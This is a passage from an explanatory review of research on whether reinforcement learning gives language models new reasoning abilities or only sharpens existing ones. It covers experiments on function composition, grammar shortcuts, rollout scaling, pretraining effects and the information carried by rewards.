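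The researchers split the functions into two sets, used one set for the second stage and built the test problems from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test, but had never practised combining them. For comparison, they trained one copy by reinforcement learning on single functions only. They trained another copy on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which the model trains on its own correct attempts.

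| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on problems with four functions rose from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. The copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems. If its only errors came from applying each function, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9), so it was mostly failing to combine them.

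The wrong answers also support this view. Yuan and colleagues had another model sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before reinforcement learning on two-function problems, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by analysing a single function. Afterwards none did, and the main remaining error was misapplying one of the functions.

Here, too, the pass@k results differed from the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found. The first-stage model caught up with the RL-trained model on problems with one or two functions as the number of attempts grew, but on five-function problems the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies trained and tested on problems their base models could already mostly solve, so there was little incentive to learn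 anything new.

The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the basic operations of both tasks, but had practised combining functions only on strings, solved 35% of three-number problems. Without that practice, it solved about 17%. A model that had practised combining functions but had not learned Countdown's basic operations failed completely.

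Composition may not have been new to this model, however. Llama was pretrained on a lot of computer code, which is full of nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after one function. Some of the later gain could therefore come from restoring a behavior that the first stage had suppressed. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise the same doubt, because the experiment started from a large pretrained model.

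### Shortcuts in a known grammar

They avoided the problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on their letter-rewriting grammar. A rule can expand one letter into several or contract several letters into one, and the pretraining data contained random chains of both. In the reinforcement-learning task, the model had to contract a long string to the single letter it came from. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so it did not penalize invalid intermediate steps.

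The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few for the single-rule steps that the harder problems needed. The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, with 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. It solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 16, from the easiest level to the hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems even at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

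It did so with two kinds of shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data. A macro step combines consecutive contractions, like the move from "bae" to "a" described earlier. A parallel step makes independent contractions at once. If "dff" contracts to "b" and "ae" to "c", the model can go straight from "dffae" to "bc". Early in training, nearly all successful solutions used plain steps. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered plain steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later. By the end, most macro steps reused shortcuts the model had already found at earlier checkpoints, rather than new ones found by chance.

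Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but far more of them were invalid. When a correct answer contains an invalid step, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy that step too, whereas GRPO tends to remove it by comparing the answer with failed attempts.

To develop the shortcuts reliably, the model needed to have seen sustained runs of contractions in pretraining, which reinforcement learning could then compress, even though no run contained a shortcut. When contractions were rare in the pretraining data, the model never reliably developed either kind of shortcut. Raising their overall share did not help much when one contraction still seldom followed another.

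Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates unfamiliar names and taught the model to eliminate one gate at a time. They tested it on circuits that were too long for this method, with 40 circuits at each of four levels. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in seven of nine cases, although no demonstration had shown this shortcut and no training problem had required it.

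The token limit somewhat exaggerates these results. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so with a higher limit it might have solved many of the longer ones step by step. Reinforcement learning clearly produced a new, shorter procedure for circuits, but it may not have made a new class of problem solvable. In the grammar experiment, a higher limit would probably have helped less, because the pretrained model failed on 6 of the 16 easiest problems even with 1,024 attempts.

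### Whether a new combination is a new skill

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the models learned nothing new, because they could already use every function, rule and gate, and reinforcement learning only taught them to combine these.

Yuan and colleagues reply that people learn in the same way. They cite the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire cognitive skills by composing simpler ones and then internalising the result. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macro steps to the chunks that chess experts use, and to lemmas, which let mathematicians use a long derivation as a single step. Long division is a simpler example, since a child who can already multiply, subtract and compare numbers still has to learn how to do it.

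A combination of existing skills can count as a new skill, since excluding all combinations would rule out most of what people call skill. But counting every longer chain as a new skill would be just as unhelpful. A sensible test is whether the model could practically never produce the procedure before reinforcement learning and can now use it on cases it did not train on. The experiments on strings, the grammar and circuits meet this test reasonably well, although "practically never" is based on about a thousand attempts in each of them.

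The dispute is therefore partly about terminology. Yue and colleagues could accept every measurement in these experiments and still call the outcome sharpening, because the probability of each new procedure was never exactly zero. The more substantial question is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a part of a procedure that it lacks.

A new primitive skill would be an operation that the model cannot perform and cannot feasibly build from operations it can perform. Invented functions are a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can teach such a skill. Llama could already remove vowels from a word when it saw the definition, so it lacked only the link between the operation and the name func_16. A proper test would need an operation that pretraining had not covered, and the model would have to learn it from reward alone, without a definition or worked examples.

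AlphaZero comes close to passing such a test. Its network learned to judge who was winning from a board position without searching ahead. Nobody could feasibly build this ability from the rules alone by working through every possible game. The network started without the ability and learned it without human games or hand-written evaluation rules.

Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can teach a language model basic functions from scratch. Yuan and colleagues leave the question open, but expect random exploration to be very inefficient. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that when the experimenters left out a third of the basic functions, reinforcement learning on the others did not recover them. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach them, because the training problems did not involve the missing functions, so learning them would not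 have increased the model's reward.

### Longer training and wider sampling

The experiments described so far used invented or highly simplified tasks. The main evidence from ordinary reasoning tasks comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reported many tasks on which the base model failed every attempt they gave it, while the trained model always succeeded.

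*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe's second version. Training ran for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 25 million rollouts, more than 50 times as many as in the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues.

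ProRL also lets the model keep moving away from where it started by periodically replacing the reference copy used for the KL penalty with the current model, which resets the penalty to zero. It loosens the cap on increases in a token's probability, so rare tokens can become common sooner, and it discards prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time can still fail a few hundred times in a row, so ProRL's change from no successes to 100% may be a rise from 1% to 100%, which the sharpening view predicts. The result is better evidence that long training on varied tasks can greatly extend what a model solves in practice than that the model could not produce the solutions before.

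Two other groups found smaller effects of the same kind. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images learned to solve longer mazes. Before training, it hardly ever solved a maze that needed more than two steps, and it never solved one of five or more steps, even with up to 512 attempts. After training with GRPO, it could solve mazes of up to about six steps.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, though some of these apparent gains are probably luck. As training continued, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. Pass@256 for the whole set can therefore fall even while the model is solving problems it previously could not.

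*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test that found no such gains. Given 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. However, the team had not tried ProRL's recipe, the version of longer training for which others had claimed success.

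ProRL itself stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues asked whether the model had reached a real limit or was just exploring too little. They continued from the 3,000-step model in two ways, one with the usual 16 rollouts per prompt and one with 512, which they call BroRL. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* gives the results of a longer run as well:

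| Further training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 134 steps, 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 419 steps, 512 rollouts | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

More rollouts raise the chance of sampling a correct solution to a hard problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has about a 40% chance. With more rollouts, the share of samples useful for training rose from 41% to 62%.

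Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, based on a simplified model of a single update to a single token. Rewarding the correct tokens that the language model sampled and penalising the wrong ones both raise the total probability of correct tokens. The tokens it did not sample can raise or lower that total. For instance, when the sampled tokens earn positive rewards overall, the update lowers the probability of every unsampled token, including correct ones.

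The expected influence of an unsampled token with probability p is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of rollouts. For a token with 1% probability, (1 − p)^N falls from 0.85 with 16 rollouts to 0.006 with 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, every correct token gained probability when the groups of rollouts were very large. The effect of unsampled tokens might explain part of the loss at large k that other studies found, though a real solution is a long chain of tokens and training takes thousands of updates.

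BroRL shows that at least one plateau came from the training method. It is weaker evidence of new skills, because the gains were mostly small and Liu and colleagues compared the runs by single-attempt accuracy, which sharpening also raises. On some benchmarks neither method brought consistent gains, and the researchers suspect that even 512 rollouts were too few for the hardest problems. They did not test any rollout counts between 16 and 512.

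In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked pass@1024 while applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They conclude that training starts with a phase of discovery, which unlocks abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, followed by a longer phase of sharpening. They also say that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts absent from the pretraining data, though they did not test this by removing concepts from the data.

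### New solutions from more reliable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making a model more reliable at small steps can itself produce a new ability, for the same reason as in the ten-step example in the previous section. In their example, training raises the success rate on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises the chance of solving the whole problem from about 0.24% to about 17%.

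The experiment used four invented systems of algebra. In one, each element is three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so BCD combined with CCC gives DEF. The models trained with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, and the test problems needed two to five operations in a row.

Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and their average success rate was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But training made some skills worse, particularly in the Llama and Gemma models, which lost accuracy on some operations they had previously done well.

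The cutoff of 128 attempts is too low to establish that the starting model could not solve a problem. With 1,024 attempts, a model with a success rate of 0.24% would solve the problem at least once about 92% of the time. The five-step example is therefore only sharpening by the standard of Yue and colleagues. The argument is much stronger for long solutions, which the starting model might not produce in any realistic number of attempts.

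Wang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions barely helped with longer problems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also favor practice on whole tasks. They trained three models on operations such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Practice on sequences usually improved performance on single operations too, but practice on single operations helped little with mixed sequences.

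He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors that accumulate over a sequence and partly to gaps in what training on single operations covers. Sequences create situations that single operations never do, such as carrying a half-finished result from an insertion into a deletion, so even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee success on sequences. Training on sequences, however, brought only modest gains on tasks that also required skills it had not covered.

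The conflict largely disappears if the models lacked different things. Any model trained on school mathematics is familiar with working through a row of algebraic operations from left to right, so the models of Wang and colleagues probably only needed to carry out each step more reliably. In the string experiment, Llama already applied single functions well but had difficulty combining them. Qu argues more generally that the success of further training may depend on which of these weaknesses a model has.

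## The view that the answer depends on the base model

Yue et al. and Yuan et al. can both be right, because their models had different abilities at the start. The models that Yue et al. tested could already solve most of the test problems occasionally, while the model in Yuan et al.'s string experiment knew every function but could seldom combine them. Qu concludes that the question has to be asked about a particular model and task, because what further training can add depends on what the model can already do.

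### Two measurements and three regimes

Qu proposes taking two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. One is effective support, which the experimenter estimates by computing pass@k at the largest practical k and reading a sample of the successes to exclude lucky guesses.

The other is coverage of primitive skills. The experimenter splits a correct solution into single operations and, for each one, gives the model the correct intermediate result and tells it which operation to perform. Coverage is the model's success rate on its worst operation, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong. A model that performs three operations correctly 99%, 95% and 20% of the time has a coverage of 20%.

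Together, the measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Primitive skills | Complete solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning | What else may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Within reach | pass@1 rises a lot, pass@k at large k only a little | – |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare | Both rise if some attempts earn a reward, otherwise neither does | Examples of combinations, easier tasks first, partial credit |
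| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Very rare | Little or none | Mid-training, SFT or distillation |

Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues in the amplification regime and those of Yuan and colleagues in the composition-limited regime. In a fourth, theoretical combination, a model solves whole problems but fails at the operations they supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign of faulty measurement. For example, the model may be using a different method or have memorized the answers.

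To help locate the weakness, the experimenter can also give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the solution. If the model often succeeds from the halfway point but never from the beginning, it probably has trouble putting the solution together.

### Three small models and two operations

Qu tested the framework with the two operations described earlier. F moves the first of five digits to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Qu used six versions of each of the three small models. Three versions learned only F, and three learned both operations. Some then also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of chains that mixed F and G. Every version got 150 GRPO updates, in three separate runs, and was rewarded only for a completely correct solution.

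The table gives the share of new chains that each version solved on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 100 chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F only, then 300 chains | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
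| F and G, then 100 chains | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

The two Qwen models that could perform both operations but had not been trained on chains of them did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward.

Gemma seems to be an exception, since it rose from 0 to 0.476 without having seen a chain. Qu checked Gemma's training logs and found that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, or about one success in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, there was a nearly two-in-three chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail. Gemma could therefore score zero on the test and still have occasional successes to learn from in training.

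Pass@64 also changed roughly as the framework predicts. For the Qwen3 model that had seen 100 chains, it rose from 0.180 to 0.482, so training enabled the model to solve many more problems at least once in 64 attempts. For the copy that had seen 300 chains, pass@64 was already 0.893 and rose to 1.000, but most of the improvement was in how reliably the model solved problems.

The versions that learned F and then trained on 300 chains are an exception. They had seen G only inside those chains. They used G correctly in some complete solutions, but got it right at most 1% of the time when tested on it alone. Their measured coverage was near zero, which would put them in the acquisition-limited regime, yet reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.40. The isolated question may have been unfamiliar to them, or they may have learned G only as part of a longer routine. In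 either case, the coverage test failed to detect a skill that the models could use.

The experiment does contain some evidence that primitive skills matter. The same 100 chains did not help models that had not learned G, but gave models that had learned it a success rate of 5% to 55% before reinforcement learning.

### Why composition started in one experiment and not in another

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about composition than Yuan and colleagues did. They used arithmetic modulo 11, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, and shuffled the symbols for the numbers in every problem. Some problems give a starting number and a list of steps and ask for the result. For example, 7 plus 3 is 10, and 10 times 4 is 40, which becomes 7. Others give the result instead and ask for the starting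 number.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason forward through the steps, backward from the end, or either way at random. Both methods can solve both kinds of problems, but forward reasoning is easier when the result is unknown and backward reasoning is easier when the start is unknown. The taught examples had two to five steps. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on problems with six to nine:

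| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| After RL on problems with 2–5 steps | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| After RL on problems with 6–9 steps | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

The model taught both methods learned within about 40 training steps to use the right one for each kind of problem. The other two models each improved only on the problems their method suited, and neither learned the other method. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown start, but stayed at about 12% on the rest.

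The researchers then chained problems together, so that each answer fed into the next problem, and applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. Accuracy rose substantially if the earlier training had included two-problem chains. Otherwise it did not rise at all, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not create it, a result they describe as in tension with the string experiment.

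The difference in starting points probably explains most of the conflict. Before its composition training, the Llama model in the string experiment solved about 5% of problems with three functions, and it then practised on easier ones with two. Even at a 5% success rate, about a third of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts, on which a model that had never seen a chain probably earned almost no reward. Their model was also much smaller than Llama, which had seen many nested function calls in computer code. A direct test would be to train the smaller model on two-part chains with reinforcement learning, without first showing it composition examples.

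*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation because it reports a similar failure on string functions, the kind of task on which Yuan and colleagues succeeded. On chains of four functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A round of supervised training on compositions brought accuracy to about 40% with the full set of functions and 48% with an easier set. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%, using half the token budget of the failed runs.

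However, tasks differ in how much composition a model needs to see beforehand. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B learned the separate skills first and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% in the zero-shot test, against 10.5% for a copy that had only imitated combined examples. Because the two models differed in both their examples and their training method, a fairer comparison gives both of them reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the model that had started with separate skills did slightly worse on two- and three-step chains but better on five-step chains, scoring 66.7% against 46.7%.

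Tasks also differ in how hard it is to combine the operations they require. He et al. included a task that requires a model to work along several branches and then merge the results. Their models were almost perfect at the single operations from the start, but accuracy on the full task soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew, even after more practice on those operations. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep track of everything a long solution requires.

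### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to produce both camps' results with a single model. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of machine-generated word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

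On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever the training problems were. This matches the finding of Yue and colleagues. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The increase reached 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

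The researchers call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many. A defender of the sharpening view could reply that the base model can, by definition, already solve such problems. The improvement on the problems with 15 to 20 operations is harder to explain that way, although 128 attempts is a modest number for concluding that a model cannot solve a problem.

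They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular story setting. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in schools. In pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model did not learn to solve long problems in it. At 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

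The researchers call 1% sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens of simple examples, far more than most specialised subjects could provide. A larger model might need a smaller share, but the experiment did not test this.

### How early reinforcement learning can start

If the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model, that effect should change as pretraining goes on. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

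After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the school problems in GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did about as well on a single attempt as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had never seen a worked solution from the training set. The early results were fragile. In a blog post also called *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, Bansal (2026) explains that some runs did not improve at all, so the team ran the earliest copies four times with different random seeds and reported the best run. In one comparison, a good run and a bad one had nearly identical training rewards and differed only on new problems.

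On the harder competition problems from MATH, reinforcement learning added 5% to 10% but never caught up with SFT. A model four times as large started from a higher score, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and reinforcement learning then matched SFT.

Bansal and colleagues also argue that sharpening is largely a side effect of SFT. When they applied reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, but both rose when they applied it directly to a pretrained copy of the model. They suggest that a model explores less if it has already seen solutions.

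That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Also, 32 attempts are too few to show that a model could not solve a problem before reinforcement learning, so pass@32 would rise even if reinforcement learning only made rare successes common.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure the effect of pretraining more systematically. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as text. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and GRPO to train them on puzzles with one correct line of play. The scaling analysis covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

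The main result is a formula for accuracy on a single attempt:

score = f(pretraining loss) + slope × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the moves in human games it has not seen. The function f converts this loss into an expected score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. For a given model, each tenfold increase in that amount adds the same number of points. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their puzzle scores after reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also learned faster, gaining more points from each tenfold increase.

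The formula implies that pretraining and reinforcement learning work best in proportion. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. However, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning in the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

Shen and colleagues also computed the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 changed so little. The researchers describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before training, but this overstates how rare they were, since a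 move with a 4% probability appears at least once in 16 attempts almost half the time.

They found the same pattern when they compared copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mathematical text. Copies with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it.

### Mid-training as preparation

Developers usually judge mid-training by how much it raises a model's scores. Qu argues that they should also judge it by whether it supplies the primitive skills and occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. Qu cites earlier work by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning.

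Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, using most of it for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning, after a short period of mid-training. Such a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

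The comparison gives both methods the same computing power, but mid-training gives the model more information because it provides worked solutions, while reinforcement learning only checks the model's own attempts. Developers cannot choose this kind of mid-training for problems where nobody has worked solutions.

This kind of preparation may also explain why some model families gain more from reinforcement learning than others. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite earlier work in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, gained about as much from reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models did. Many well-known experiments used Qwen models, so their results may partly reflect how Alibaba had already trained those models.

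*Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends starting even earlier, by mixing questions that require several steps of reasoning into pretraining from an early stage. In its experiments, fine-tuning could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it ran for about as long as pretraining had. The experiments do not directly test whether reinforcement learning could build those skills.

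### Whether the framework predicts results in advance

A framework explains very little if researchers can fit any result into one of its regimes afterwards. To be useful, it has to predict which models will improve.

In Qu's experiment, support alone predicts well which versions improve. Of the 18 versions, nine had solved at least one test problem before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. The other nine had solved none, and eight of them gained nothing, with Gemma the exception. Predicting improvement only for versions that had already solved a problem would have been right in 17 of 18 cases.

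Coverage is a less accurate predictor. Seven of the nine versions that could perform both operations improved, but so did three of the nine that failed at G, so a rule based on coverage would have been right in 13 of 18 cases. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not establish that considering coverage as well as support improves predictions. This matters because coverage separates the composition-limited regime from the acquisition-limited one. Without that distinction, the framework adds little to the claim that reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with, which follows from how GRPO computes its advantages.

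Qu also notes that there is no principled way yet to choose the thresholds between the regimes. The experiments used small models and two artificial operations, whereas a real mathematical problem can be split into steps in many ways, and each way may give a different coverage. The test in which the model is given part of a solution may be easier to apply to real problems, because it needs a correct solution but no agreed list of skills.

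Another weakness of the framework is that no result can count against it if every surprising success is attributed to hidden support. The test problems suggested that Gemma had no support, and evidence to the contrary appeared only after it had improved. Qu's protocol guards against such after-the-fact explanations by requiring the experimenter to fix the thresholds before training, and Qu suggests basing them on the number of attempts the training run will make. A solution with a probability of 1 in 20,000 should turn up about five times in 100,000 attempts, but a run of 2,000 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time.

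Other experiments come closer to a real forecast. Bansal and colleagues found that a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards, but models that start higher would also finish higher if training added the same amount to all of them. In a stronger test, Shen and colleagues left out one training run at a time, fitted their formula to the others, and predicted the missing run's score well from its pretraining loss. But the formula predicts an average score across many puzzles, not whether a model will learn to solve a particular kind of puzzle that it has always failed.

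Any forecast based on a model's state at the start also leaves out the spillover from easier problems to harder ones during training.

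## Whether a model can learn from tasks it never solves

Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task about once in 100,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 59% of attempts. The three views differ most on whether reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on each step from 10% to 90%, because at 10% the model hardly ever earns a reward.

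Under GRPO, a model learns nothing about a task from a group of rollouts that all fail, so what matters is how often a group contains a success. Many experiments use groups of 16:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 6,250 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 196 |
| 30% | 1 in 412 | 1 in 26 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 40% |
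| 70% | 17% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | ~100% |

If every prompt were as hard as the one in the first row, a run with 512 prompts per update and 16 rollouts per prompt would produce one success about every 12 updates. A smaller run with 48 prompts per update would produce one about every 130 updates.

The table also suggests why a long period without visible progress can end abruptly. When the success rate on each step rises from 10% to 20%, full solutions become 32 times as common, but 195 out of 196 groups still contain none. At 50% per step, two in five groups contain at least one, so the model regularly gets useful feedback. The reward for the full task contributes almost nothing to the early rise in per-step success, so that improvement has to come from another source.

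Some tasks that a model seems never to solve don't have this problem, because it does occasionally solve them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model that has failed a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 attempts would contain a success.

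### How much information a reward carries

Rare successes also limit how much a model can learn in total. A pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit, and it carries less when the answer is predictable. If p is the chance of success:

information per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.011 bits when p is one in a thousand. For the five-step task, where the model has a 10% chance of getting each step right, it gives about 0.00018 bits. The model needs 100,000 attempts on average to solve that task once, and the rewards for all those attempts together carry about 18 bits.

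Supervised training gives a model a target for every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimated that each token offers about 3 bits of information during most of pretraining, whereas a whole reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens or more in reinforcement learning offers less than one bit. Pretraining therefore offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token, and more than a million times as much when agents write a million tokens per task.

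The Initiative points out that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less under either method. Bits also differ in value, since whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing and the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that each of the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run provided at most one bit of information. That comes to about 660 kilobytes in total, less than a typical phone photo, yet it was enough for the model's large gain on AIME.

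One explanation is that a few bits are enough if they are about success and the model can already nearly do the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that most of the information in next-token training has little to do with whether an attempt succeeds, while a reward carries information only about success. As evidence, it notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a target for every token. Picking one of a thousand procedures that a model can nearly carry out takes only about ten bits, far fewer than spelling out an unfamiliar one.

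The same essay accepts most of the claims that the sharpening view depends on. It says that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and that a model must already succeed at a reasonable rate before reinforcement learning can work, which is why developers put so much work into mid-training.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little a model has to store. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a handful of added numbers that adjust its existing parameters. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the school problems in GSM8K:

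| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well, which fits the idea that SFT makes a model absorb a lot of irrelevant detail.

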